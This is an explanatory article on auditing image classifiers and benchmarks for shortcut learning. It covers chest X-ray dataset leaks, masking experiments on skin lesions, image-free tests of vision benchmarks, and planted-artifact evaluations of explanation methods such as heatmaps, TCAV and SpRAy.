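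Fifteen computer science students with some training in machine learning each looked at 12 groups of 20 pictures, without knowing which method had produced each group. For each group, they wrote down the kind of picture that the network seemed to have trouble with. The researchers searched for more pictures that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if the network's accuracy on those pictures was more than 20 points below its accuracy on pictures of the object in general. They found enough pictures to judge 136 of the 180 descriptions.

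| Source of the pictures | Correct descriptions | Pictures that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant, but PlaneSpot's was not. Domino's 73% is encouraging, though the study's design may have favored Domino slightly. Domino groups pictures by CLIP embeddings, and the researchers also used CLIP to search for pictures matching each description, although they checked the results by hand.

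PlaneSpot's groups were as easy to describe as Domino's, but their descriptions were correct much less often. Across both algorithms, the number of pictures that fitted a description was almost unrelated to whether the description was correct. When at least 15 of the 20 pictures fitted, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% overall.

Johnson and colleagues attribute this to the algorithms looking for errors and so showing an unrepresentative sample. Suppose a network misses 30% of aeroplanes whether or not there is snow. If 200 of the aeroplane photographs are snowy, it will miss about 60, and an algorithm that gathers similar errors could fill the screen with 20 snowy aeroplanes. A viewer would naturally blame the snow, although it makes no difference. To discover this, the viewer would have to see the snowy pictures that the network got right. Some participants said they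 wanted to look up other images to test their guess.

People also disagreed about what they saw. Three participants looked at each group, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the algorithms' slices and different descriptions for 30%. One slice they agreed on showed broccoli on pizza. A single reviewer's description of a slice is therefore weak evidence, even if the pictures seem to have something obvious in common.

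The study used naturally occurring errors, which makes it realistic but leaves the full list of the network's faults unknown. It measures how often people's suspicions were right, but without that list it can't measure how many faults they missed.

### Testing subgroups that are already known

Auditors don't need to discover slices when records already list each patient's group, as in audits from metadata. In a 2026 study in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, researchers led by Fayyaz Minhas used known subgroups to test programs that predict a tumour's genetic and molecular features from microscope images. They analysed more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers, according to the University of Warwick's press release, *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*.

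Mutations in the BRAF gene, for example, often occur together with microsatellite instability (MSI), another feature of some tumours. A program could learn to recognise MSI and use it to predict the mutation, which would work only as long as the two go together.

A hypothetical program that responds only to MSI shows why subgroups help. Suppose 80 of 100 tumours with the mutation have MSI, as do 90 of 900 tumours without it. Across all 1,000 tumours, the program's AUC for predicting the mutation is 0.85. But it gives the same score to all 170 tumours with MSI, so its AUC within that group is 0.5, no better than guessing.

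The real programs were substantially less accurate within subgroups such as MSI-positive tumours or high-grade breast cancers, although the press release doesn't give figures for the drop. Some of the drop may not reflect a flaw in the programs, because a subgroup can be harder to judge for other reasons. Still, a program that detected the mutation directly would be less likely to lose accuracy when every patient had MSI.

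The researchers also compared the programs with a simple alternative, predicting from the tumour's grade alone. Pathologists already assign this grade by looking at the tissue. For some of the predictions, grade alone was around 75% accurate, which makes the programs' accuracy of just over 80% much less impressive. This comparison requires no access to the programs' inner workings.

MSI and grade are real properties of the tumour, not artifacts, so they are more like the water beneath the boats in VOC. The same test would work for an artifact such as a scanner or a hospital, as long as somebody had recorded it and each group included patients both with and without the mutation.

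## Hiding the object to see what the rest of the image gives away

Testing a program within subgroups requires a record of the suspected attribute. An auditor who doesn't have a particular attribute in mind can instead hide the object the label refers to and check whether a model can still predict the label. For the VOC horses, the auditor would black out everything inside the annotators' boxes, train a new classifier on the altered pictures and test it on altered pictures it hasn't seen. A classifier that had learned only the watermark would still score well above chance. That score would show that something outside the boxes predicts the label, but wouldn't identify it.

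Hiding the object and retraining tests the dataset, whereas removing a suspected cue from the pictures shown to a finished model, as Bach and colleagues did with the tag, tests whether that model relies on the cue. Retraining can reveal a cue that nobody has thought of, but because the new classifier has nothing else to learn from, it might use a cue that a classifier able to see the horse would ignore, as the neural network ignored the tag. Researchers who study language datasets make the same distinction. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) and *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) both treat success on part of the input as a sign that a cue exists, and use edited inputs to test whether a model relies on it.

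### Chest X-rays without the lungs

In early 2020, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Most took their positive images from one collection on GitHub and their negative images from others. Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, tested whether a network could identify which collection an X-ray came from with the lungs hidden. They used the GitHub collection, which then had 144 frontal X-rays, and three larger ones: one from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), one called CheXpert, and one of children's X-rays from the competition website Kaggle. They scaled each X-ray so its shorter side was 360 pixels, blacked out a 300-by-300-pixel square in the middle, and trained AlexNet, an older neural network, to identify the collection. It distinguished every pair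 of collections with an AUC of at least 0.928.

In many of the published tests, a network could have scored high either by diagnosing COVID-19 or by recognizing which collection an image came from. Narin and colleagues, for instance, had reported 98% accuracy at separating 50 COVID-19 cases in the GitHub collection from 50 healthy cases on Kaggle. With most of the lungs hidden, AlexNet separated those two collections with an AUC of 0.993. The 98% is therefore poor evidence that the network had learned to recognize the disease, although it might have.

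The black square left some lung visible at the edges, and the shapes of the X-rays could also have helped the network tell the collections apart. Maguolo and Nanni squeezed every X-ray into a square before training, so the black square in an oblong X-ray would have become oblong too. In another run, they cropped the X-rays to similar proportions and evened out their contrast, and the AUCs were still 0.921 or higher. The network recognised 59 of the 144 GitHub X-rays, down from 88 but still more than the 36 or so expected from guessing among four collections.

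Maguolo and Nanni also looked for a fairer way to test detectors. They trained AlexNet on the GitHub collection and two of the others, then tested it on new GitHub X-rays and the collection they had left out, again with the lungs hidden. A fair test would have given an AUC of 0.5. The AUC was 0.68 with the NIH collection left out, 0.62 with CheXpert and 0.36 with the children's X-rays. The 0.36 is also a sign of leaking information, because the network tended to rate the children's X-rays as more like COVID-19 than the real cases. Maguolo and Nanni think it had learned what the other two training collections looked like and classified anything else as COVID-19.

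### Whether the detectors used what leaked

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined detectors trained on whole X-rays. The positive training images came from the GitHub collection, which by then held 408 X-rays, and the negative ones came from the NIH's CXR14. The detectors did well on new images from these sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in and around Valencia.

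A drop like this could also occur because many of the GitHub images came from figures in scientific papers, which might show the disease more clearly than ordinary hospital X-rays do. To test this, the team counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, but the drop remained.

The team then edited X-rays to find out what the detectors relied on. X-rays usually carry a small marker that shows which side of the body is which, and its style differed between the two sources. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray cut the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the positive one by a factor of about 280 and raised them for the negative one by a factor of about a million. Any edit might disturb a network, so DeGrave and colleagues also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. They calculated

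p = (r + 1) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of random swaps and r is the number that had a larger effect than the marker. The p-values were about 0.001 and 0.005, so no random patch had a larger effect on the positive X-ray and only four did on the negative one. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of a negative X-ray, where they tended to appear in positive ones, multiplied the odds by about 700. These results are for individual X-rays, so they show that position and markers can sway the detector strongly, but not how many diagnoses depend on them.

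Tests at outside hospitals can miss a shortcut if the same correlation exists there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays had entered the body from the front or back, at both familiar and new hospitals. If either correlates with COVID-19 in both places, a detector can use it and still pass the outside test. Differences in the patients' position also appeared in both datasets. The researchers therefore attribute only a minority of their detectors' performance to real signs of the disease.

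Collecting all the images in one region didn't solve the problem either. The detectors the team trained on the Spanish X-rays, whose positive and negative cases came from the same regional hospital system, also did well on new images from that source and badly on images from elsewhere. Maguolo and Nanni had suggested finding a collection that resembled the GitHub images, but a collection that looks similar to people may not be similar enough.

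Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, ran both kinds of test on the same 93,203 chest X-rays from Valencia. They trained one network on whole X-rays and others on X-rays with the lungs hidden or with everything except the lungs hidden. A network trained on X-rays with a rectangle covering the lungs still detected pneumonia with an AUC of 0.74. They also trained a simple program on only the patient's birth year, the patient's sex and the direction of the beam. It reached an AUC of 0.60 for pneumonia, so chance was too low a baseline for some of the leaked information, but the area outside the rectangle revealed more than those three facts did.

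The network trained on whole X-rays did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible, for all five conditions the team studied. This is more direct evidence of what a trained network relies on, but this one was trained without masked X-rays, and the black areas themselves could have caused errors.

Looking outside the lungs is medically sound for some of the conditions, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, which can be visible outside their outline. Pneumonia is an infection of the lungs themselves, so the result for pneumonia is harder to attribute to real signs of disease outside them.

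Developers sometimes do the opposite and keep only the lungs. Arias-Londoño, Gómez-García and Moro-Velázquez (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence applied to chest X-Ray images*, compiled more than 79,500 X-rays from different sources and reported 91.5% accuracy at sorting them into COVID-19, pneumonia and controls from the lung region alone. Keeping only the lungs removes markers at the edges of the image, but a scanner's contrast and sharpness affect the lungs too. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looked for these two cues with networks that were each designed to respond to one of them. It found both cues in COVIDx, a COVID-19 collection assembled by computer scientists, and neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three collections could still contain other cues that the networks can't detect.

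### Skin with the lesion covered

The black shape left by hiding a lesion can help predict the label. Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, accounted for this when they hid skin lesions in 2,594 images from the ISIC archive. They first blacked out each lesion along its outline. Because an irregular outline is a sign of melanoma, they then covered each lesion with a box instead. Melanomas also tend to be larger than harmless lesions, so in the final version the researchers made every box at least 250 pixels on each side, enough to cover about 70% of a 299-by-299-pixel image. They trained and tested a separate set of networks on each version.

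Their follow-up, *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (Bissoto, Valle and Avila, 2020), gives the exact AUCs and repeats the experiment with one change. It replaces everything outside the lesion with the average of the training images, so the surroundings are always the same.

| What the network saw of the lesion | AUC with the real surroundings | AUC with average surroundings |
|---|---|---|
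| All of it | 0.863 | 0.815 |
| Its outline, filled with black | 0.773 | 0.727 |
| A black box over it | 0.771 | 0.670 |
| A black box over about 70% of the picture | 0.711 | 0.598 |

The 2019 paper stresses that 0.711 is higher than the 0.67 that 157 German dermatologists averaged. This comparison is weak because the dermatologists judged a different set of 100 pictures and hadn't trained on thousands of images from the same archive.

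Bissoto and colleagues use the right-hand column to measure the importance of the surroundings, but it is also a useful check on the masks. By their description, only the black shape varies from picture to picture in the lower three rows, yet the AUC is 0.727 for the outline and still 0.598 for the largest boxes. The boxes vary because the researchers centred each one on its lesion and let it exceed 250 pixels if the lesion needed it, so a large box could still suggest melanoma. The mask alone accounts for nearly half of the amount by which the 0.711 exceeds 0.5. This is only a rough guide because AUCs don't add up neatly, but some of the apparent leak came from the audit's own masks.

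The 2019 paper's sanity check blacked out every picture completely, which gave an AUC of 0.5. This rules out a fault in the scoring but can't detect a leak from the masks, because blacking out the whole picture removes the masks too.

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) points out that a retrained classifier can learn to infer the class from the location of the hidden pixels alone. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) gives the example of sunglasses, which are still easy to recognise as a black silhouette. As a control, the second paper uses broken masks, whose shapes should carry little information. An auditor can also train a classifier on the masks alone and use its score as the baseline instead of chance, or hide the same area in every picture, as Maguolo and Nanni did.

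Testing on outside data doesn't remove this leak. When the researchers trained on ISIC and tested on 872 pictures from a teaching atlas, the largest boxes gave an AUC of 0.715 with the real surroundings and 0.641 with average ones. The 2019 paper suggests that the two collections may share a bias. Melanomas probably also tend to be large in both collections, which would make large boxes informative.

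The surrounding skin still seems to help, since the AUC was higher with it than without it. In 2019, the researchers thought this skin was unlikely to be legitimate evidence, because doctors' checklists don't consider the skin at the edge of the picture. A year later, they acknowledged that it might provide real context for a diagnosis, just as water can help identify a boat.

To find the source, they marked seven possible artifacts by hand in every picture: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches. Each had only a modest correlation with the diagnosis. The networks might combine several weak cues, but Bissoto and colleagues think the main causes are more likely to be differences in equipment or procedure that people can't see. The links that Drenkow and colleagues found between diagnosis, year and image size would fit this.

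The masking results don't show what a network relies on when it can see the lesion, but an experiment on patients' skin did show this for one cue, violet surgical ink. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) reports that investigators compared the outputs of a skin-cancer detector approved for use in Europe before and after marking the skin, and found that the detector relied partly on the ink.

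### What a score at chance can hide

Sourget and colleagues also tested networks on 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye, labelled for glaucoma. Doctors diagnose the disease from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The retrained networks had an AUC of 0.58 when the disc was blacked out along its outline and 0.44 when a box covered it. Both are close to chance, as expected if the rest of the photograph contains no information about the diagnosis.

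A result like this doesn't prove that the dataset has no artifacts, because hiding the object also hides anything on top of it. If an auditor covered the cardboard boxes in ImageNet's "carton" pictures, they would also cover the factory watermark, and the network couldn't learn it.

An artifact can also depend on the hidden and visible parts together. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) demonstrates this with a dataset of paired sentences, labelled by how the second relates to the first. The researchers added a code word to each sentence so that neither word alone predicts the label, but the two together always identify it. A program that reads both sentences can therefore get every label right without understanding either, but it does no better than chance if it reads only one. Similarly, a scanner's mark at the edge of an image might identify the diagnosis only in combination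 with a certain grain in the lesion.

### Questions that don't need the picture

Many newer benchmarks ask a question about a picture or video instead of giving it one label. An auditor can withhold the picture or video and keep the question, which avoids the trouble with masks. Earlier tests usually gave the questions to an existing model, so they measured what the model could already answer but not what it could learn from patterns in the benchmark. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that designers train a text-only model on the test questions before releasing the benchmark. Designers divide the questions into five parts, train on four, score the model on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been held out once.

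They applied this to Qwen2-7B, a language model that can't process images. For multiple-choice questions, its score is the average probability it assigned to the right answer. For questions that ask for a number, the score depends on how close its answer was.

| Benchmark | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 |
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 |
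| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 |

The biggest gains were on CV-Bench and VSI-Bench, whose designers generated questions from templates. In VSI-Bench, which asks about rooms shown in videos, the answer to more than half the counting questions is "2". When CV-Bench asks which of two objects is closer, the answer is books 60 times out of 64.

MMMU, which tests academic subjects, shows why a small gain doesn't mean that a question needs its picture. GPT-4o, a larger model, answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the pictures, and Brown and colleagues think it did so mostly from knowledge. Similarly, a model that knows roughly how tall refrigerators are can answer a question about one's height without looking at it. Such questions are poor tests of sight, even though the knowledge that answers them isn't an artifact.

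Brown and colleagues also trained a model that accepts video, using 10,000 new questions made with VSI-Bench's templates. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and 18.8 without, so most of the gain evidently didn't require them. The researchers then removed 54% of the benchmark's questions, which they chose using patterns in the answers. The gap between the trained model's scores with and without the videos grew from 12.4 points to 16.7. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4 on average, so the choice of questions made the difference.

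In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about images, such as what kind of fracture was visible in an X-ray, without supplying any images or mentioning that they were missing. On average, the models described details of the missing images more than 60% of the time, without expressing doubt. The researchers call this the mirage effect.

They then gave four leading models of the time the questions from six established benchmarks without the images. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy. That figure is hard to interpret because it includes answers that guessing would get right. On MicroVQA, a set of five-option questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored about 44% without images and 61.5% with them, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. Random guessing would score 20%, and subtracting that from both scores lowers the share kept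 to 57%. The problem is worse for VQA-RAD, whose questions have yes-or-no answers. A model that scored 70% with the images would keep 71% of that accuracy by guessing at random without them.

Asadi and colleagues also state that, on every benchmark, each model's score without images was higher than the gain from adding them. The counts later in the paper don't all support this. Gemini 3 Pro is listed as answering 335 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions (32%) correctly without images, and adding images raised its score by 37 percentage points.

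The paper's strongest evidence comes from a small text-only model. The researchers trained it on about 573,000 public training questions from ReXVQA, a benchmark of questions about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On a held-out test, it beat all the leading models they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average, though the radiologists hadn't studied half a million similar questions. The model it was built on came out a year before the benchmark, so it probably hadn't seen the answers. ReXVQA's questions clearly contain clues to many of their answers. This doesn't show that the leading models had been using the same clues, and their lower scores suggest that they weren't using all of them.

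The wording of a blind test also affects the score. GPT-5.1 did worse when the researchers told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they simply left the image out. They suggest that the model picks up hidden patterns only when it behaves as though it can see, but say they haven't identified the mechanism. A benchmark designer who asks a model to guess may therefore underestimate how many questions it can answer without the image.

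Asadi and colleagues clean a benchmark by removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. With three models, this removed 77% of MicroVQA. Much of that could be luck, because if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions. The remaining questions are also likely to be harder than average, because all three models got them wrong without the image. GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell to 15.4% on these questions, below the 20% expected from guessing. The researchers warn against treating such scores as absolute. Asking each question several times with the options in a different order, and removing only those that a model consistently gets right, would keep more of the benchmark.

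## How well audits find artifacts that were planted

Hiding the lungs exposed a leak in the COVID-19 collections, and clustering heatmaps exposed the border around VOC's aeroplanes. Nobody can calculate from these successes how often the methods fail, because the artifacts they missed are still unknown. SpRAy found two artifacts that affected VOC models, the watermark and the border. It may have found them all, but if there were 20, it missed 90% of them.

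Researchers plant an artifact themselves so that they know what an audit should find. They can then count misses (planted artifacts the audit doesn't flag) and false alarms (flags where nothing is wrong). Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on slices they already knew about, and it missed 64% of them.

False alarms matter most when artifacts are rare. Suppose 50 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes have an artifact, and an audit misses 10% of these and raises a false alarm on 10% of the others. It will flag 45 classes correctly and 95 wrongly, so only about a third of the flagged classes will have an artifact.

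### Cues the auditor expects and cues the auditor doesn't

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues distinguished between an auditor who suspects a particular artifact and one who doesn't know what to look for. They used hand X-rays sorted by stage of growth, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten breeds of dog. In one class of each dataset, they planted a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared only on images of children who hadn't reached puberty.

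A network can ignore an artifact, as VOC's neural network ignored the watermark, so the researchers checked whether their own networks relied on the planted artifacts. They added each artifact to pictures that a network had assigned to other classes and measured how often its answer changed to the artifact's class. They called a network faulty if its answer changed more than 85% of the time, and sound if it changed less than 10% of the time for every artifact and class.

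They tested four kinds of heatmap, all based on gradients, which measure how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. They compared heatmaps using a standard measure of visual similarity, and treated values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range across the four methods for the hand X-rays.

| Heatmaps compared | Tag | Blur |
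|---|---|---|
| Faulty network's, on pictures with the artifact, and a map of the artifact alone | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Faulty and sound networks', on pictures without the artifact | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Faulty and sound networks', on pictures with the artifact | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |
| Sound network's, on pictures with the artifact, and a map of the artifact alone | 0.46–0.61 | not given |

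The first row represents an auditor who suspects the artifact and picks pictures that have it. The heatmaps highlighted the tag fairly well but barely highlighted the blur.

The second row represents an auditor who suspects nothing and sees only pictures without the artifact. If a faulty network's heatmaps look like a sound one's, the auditor can't tell from them that anything is wrong. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps failed this test, but for the tag only one method, Guided Backpropagation, had a similarity as high as 0.75. The other three scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity on the researchers' own scale, so their heatmaps did differ between the two networks. That difference might not help an auditor, because two sound networks trained separately could differ just as much, and the paper's tables don't include that comparison. The auditor also can't notice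 the tag in a heatmap of a hand that doesn't have one.

Heatmaps of sound networks, which ignored the tag, also resembled a map of the tag alone. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient method scored 0.76 for sound networks and 0.71 for faulty ones, so an auditor relying on it would have been more suspicious of the sound ones.

Another method, TCAV, tests whether a network responds to a concept that the auditor chooses. The auditor collects pictures with and without the concept. A program finds the direction in the network's internal values that separates the two sets, then measures how sensitive a class's score is to a step in that direction. When the researchers tested for each artifact, TCAV exposed the tag and the stripes but missed the blur. When they tested only for the parts of the hand that radiologists examine, they couldn't tell the faulty networks' results from those of the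 sound networks. TCAV was less prone to false alarms than the heatmaps.

Influence functions, the third kind of explanation, estimate which training pictures most affected a network's prediction for a test picture. For a tagged test picture, more of the top-ranked training pictures had tags when the network was faulty than when it was not. But the auditor would have to choose a tagged test picture and notice the tags in the top-ranked training pictures.

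The researchers also tested a program that finds concepts automatically by cutting pictures into segments. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the pictures they tried, and it didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

They then showed explanations to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned a randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals, but not the others. The table gives the median ratings.

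| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV gave the faulty model a median below 3. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective for people who don't know what to look for. The ratings support this conclusion if "effective" means getting people to reject the model. But even without a warning, people who saw any of the explanations rated the faulty model a point lower than those who saw only predictions, and the paper marks these results as statistically significant. Those who saw heatmaps or TCAV also rated it a point below the sound model. The explanations seem to have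 made people somewhat more cautious, which is useful, but a lower rating doesn't identify the artifact.

The heatmap test for unsuspected artifacts is harder than a real dataset audit in one respect, because it uses only pictures without the artifact. An auditor who has the training pictures can also look at ones that contain it. If a fifth of the pictures in a class have a tag, ten heatmaps chosen at random from that class will include at least one tagged picture 89% of the time, though the auditor still has to notice the tag.

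### A more favourable result on chest X-rays

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They planted three artifacts in chest X-rays from CheXpert: a hospital tag, bright vertical lines, and a slanting edge that hid part of the bottom of the image. They added each artifact to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the X-rays of patients with an enlarged heart, and to no others. The test images had the same proportions, so the networks' scores rose as the artifact became more common, reaching an AUC of almost 1 at 100%.

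Each heatmap's score was the share of the artifact's pixels that were in the hottest tenth of the picture. If a tag covers 400 pixels and 300 of them are in the hottest tenth, the score is 0.75. A random heatmap would score about 0.1. A second measure compared heatmaps of the same X-ray with and without the artifact, which ought to differ if the artifact changed the diagnosis.

SHAP and Attri-Net performed best of the six methods. SHAP estimates how much each part of a picture contributes to the score by hiding parts in different combinations. It did extremely well on tags but poorly on the bright lines. Sun and colleagues think this is because SHAP divides the picture into patches, and a patch can easily cover a whole tag. Attri-Net had the best balance of results. It is a classifier that draws an explanatory map for each disease and bases its diagnosis on that map.

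The gradient methods did poorly. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the artifact about equally whether or not the network relied on it.

The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions suggest. Sun and colleagues scored only X-rays on which the artifact flipped the diagnosis, and they did so with a program that was given the artifact's location. This is close to Adebayo and colleagues' test for a suspected artifact, in which heatmaps also did well on the tag. All three of Sun and colleagues' artifacts were visible, whereas Adebayo and colleagues' methods did worst on the blur. Adebayo and colleagues' earlier study didn't include SHAP or Attri-Net. Guided Backpropagation was prone to false alarms in both studies.

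Sun and colleagues recommend SHAP for checking an already trained network, which is good advice for someone who suspects a visible artifact. Their claim that SHAP and Attri-Net can "reliably identify faulty model behavior" goes further than their evidence, because nobody in their experiments had to spot the artifact. They acknowledge that experiments with people would be the ultimate test.

*Attri-Net* (2024), a later paper on the same classifier, planted the text "CXR-ROOM1" on X-rays of enlarged hearts. The classifier can produce a summary picture for a whole diagnosis, and the text was readable in the one for enlarged hearts. This example is closer to real discovery, because an auditor could have seen the tag without already suspecting it was there.

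The text also appeared faintly in the summary for edema, a build-up of fluid, although the researchers had planted it only for enlarged hearts. They suggest this happened because the two conditions are correlated. An artifact attached to one diagnosis can therefore become a cue for another.

### Clues that a program can use

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, criticised Adebayo and colleagues' measures as hard to interpret. To show this, they made artificial heatmaps for a simple task, some ideal and some pure noise. On the measure for a suspected artifact, the ideal heatmaps scored 1.000 and the noise scored 0.965. This small gap makes it hard to tell a useful heatmap from a useless one, at least on this task.

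Cardozo and colleagues instead train a program to decide, from an explanation, whether the network behind it is faulty. The program's accuracy is the score, and 50% is no better than guessing. For each artifact, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks on pictures of simple shapes. They then trained the program on explanations from 70 of each and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each.

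| Planted artifact | Accuracy from heatmaps | Accuracy from influential training pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Small square in a corner | 79.9% | 88.7% |
| Vertical stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% |
| Noise over the whole picture | 71.7% | 79.5% |

The program was also between 84% and 90% accurate when using heatmaps of pictures without the artifact, as long as they came from the class that normally had it. For the square and the stripe, this may be because a faulty network still responds to the spot where the artifact would be. If so, heat in an empty corner could be a useful warning to a human auditor too.

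This is good evidence that explanations contain information about hidden artifacts, but it doesn't show that an auditor could extract it. The program had learned from explanations labelled faulty or sound, and the faulty networks all had the same artifact as those in the test. An auditor usually has one network and no such labels, and would already have to know what the artifact was to train 70 networks with it.

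### When the artifact is in the metadata

Pavlak and colleagues also planted artifacts to test their method for auditing metadata. They tried 36 combinations of artifact and strength of link to the label, and the method classified the artifact as detectable in 32. The four misses were all light JPEG compression, which changed the AUC of classifiers trained on the images by an average of 0.0003. A simple count of misses therefore makes the method look slightly worse than it is.

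They also added random noise of decreasing strength. The method detected noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 but not 0.001. At 0.001, even a network trained to recognise the noise had an AUC of only 0.53, so there was little to detect.

These results aren't comparable with those for heatmaps, because the method used a record of which images contained the artifact. OSCAR, which compares the heatmaps of three models, needs one too. Achara and colleagues include a statistical test for accepting or rejecting the suspected shortcut, so other researchers could count the test's misses and false alarms at a chosen threshold.

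### When only a few pictures break the pattern

Many methods for repairing a model require labels showing which training pictures have the artifact. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) used five two-class datasets to test whether SpRAy could supply these labels when pictures are scarce.

| Dataset | What the label names | Misleading cue |
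|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small red square | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Whether a person is smiling | How opaque a planted watermark is |
| CelebA Blond | Whether a person is blond | Whether the person is a man or a woman |
| Camelyon17 | Whether tissue contains cancer | The hospital, which affects the colour of the image |
| Follicles | Maturity of an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle |

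The first four datasets each had 800 training and 200 validation pictures. In one version, the cue matched the label in 98% of each class, which left eight exceptions per class for training and two for validation. In another version, only one class had so few exceptions. The researchers did not alter the follicle pictures, which already had a natural link between size and maturity.

SpRAy works well when pictures with and without the artifact are both common. In Delzer and Bender's test on handwritten zeros, half of them coloured red, the heatmaps formed two distinct clusters, one for zeros that the network recognised by colour and one for those it recognised by shape. They also point out that SpRAy can cluster relevance values from deeper in the network instead of pixel heatmaps. This can separate cues that overlap in the picture, such as colour and texture.

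In the harder tests, SpRAy performed poorly with complex cues and severe imbalance. The pictures of blond people were difficult because a network can infer gender from many features, such as beards, make-up and chin shape, so the heatmaps didn't separate into clear groups.

A rough calculation shows why exceptions are hard to isolate when they are this rare. In the 98% version, each class has 500 training and validation pictures, ten of which are exceptions. Suppose SpRAy finds all ten and labels 98% of the other 490 correctly. It will also mislabel about ten ordinary pictures as exceptions, so about half of its "exception" labels will be wrong. A program that labelled all 500 pictures as ordinary would also be 98% accurate, but it would find no exceptions.

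Labelling errors can then undermine the repair. Deep Feature Reweighting, one of the methods Delzer and Bender tested, retrains a network's last layer on equal numbers of pictures from each group, so that the cue no longer predicts the label. If the smallest group has eight pictures, the four groups have 32 in total. But if half of the 16 pictures labelled as exceptions actually follow the usual pattern, the cue will still match the label in 24 of the 32, and retraining will still reward the network for using it.

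Delzer and Bender tested four repair methods with the true labels and with SpRAy's. They conclude that the need for such labels makes many of these methods hard to use in practice, since labelling by hand is often infeasible and SpRAy has trouble in the hardest cases.

The most consistently effective repair, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, doesn't require these labels. A program edits each picture until the network's prediction changes, and a teacher judges whether the edit changed the true class. If it changed only the cue, the edited picture is added to the training set with its original label, which adds to the rare groups. The teacher would normally be a human expert, but in experiments it can be a model that doesn't rely on the cue. An auditor is unlikely to have such a model, and an expert would need time to judge all the edited pictures.

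Having few exceptions also makes it hard to tell whether a repair has worked. Suppose one repaired network gets 80% of the exceptions right and another gets 50%. If the validation set has only two exceptions, the worse network will do at least as well on them as the better one about 44% of the time. Delzer and Bender found that choosing between models was unreliable for this reason.

### What researchers don't plant

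Researchers in these trials planted artifacts they could imagine, such as tags, stripes, blurred backgrounds and noise, so a miss rate measured on hospital tags is a poor guide to how often an audit would miss something as unexpected as the padding around the aeroplanes.

Researchers also tend to plant one cue at a time. Delzer and Bender do this, although they note that several can be present at once. The horse pictures in VOC had both watermarks and hurdles as cues, and an auditor who found the watermark might stop looking and miss the hurdles. UrbanCars has two planted cues, but Li and colleagues used it to test repairs.

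Planted cues are often unusually strong. In Delzer and Bender's 98% version, the correlation (phi) between cue and label is 0.96, compared with about 0.44 for VOC's watermark and 0.62 for the natural cue in the follicle pictures. Adebayo and colleagues compared networks that relied heavily on an artifact with networks that hardly used it, but included none that relied on it moderately. Sun and colleagues' 20% setting is more realistic, since about a fifth of VOC's horse pictures had the watermark. But they scored only X-rays on which the artifact determined the network's answer.

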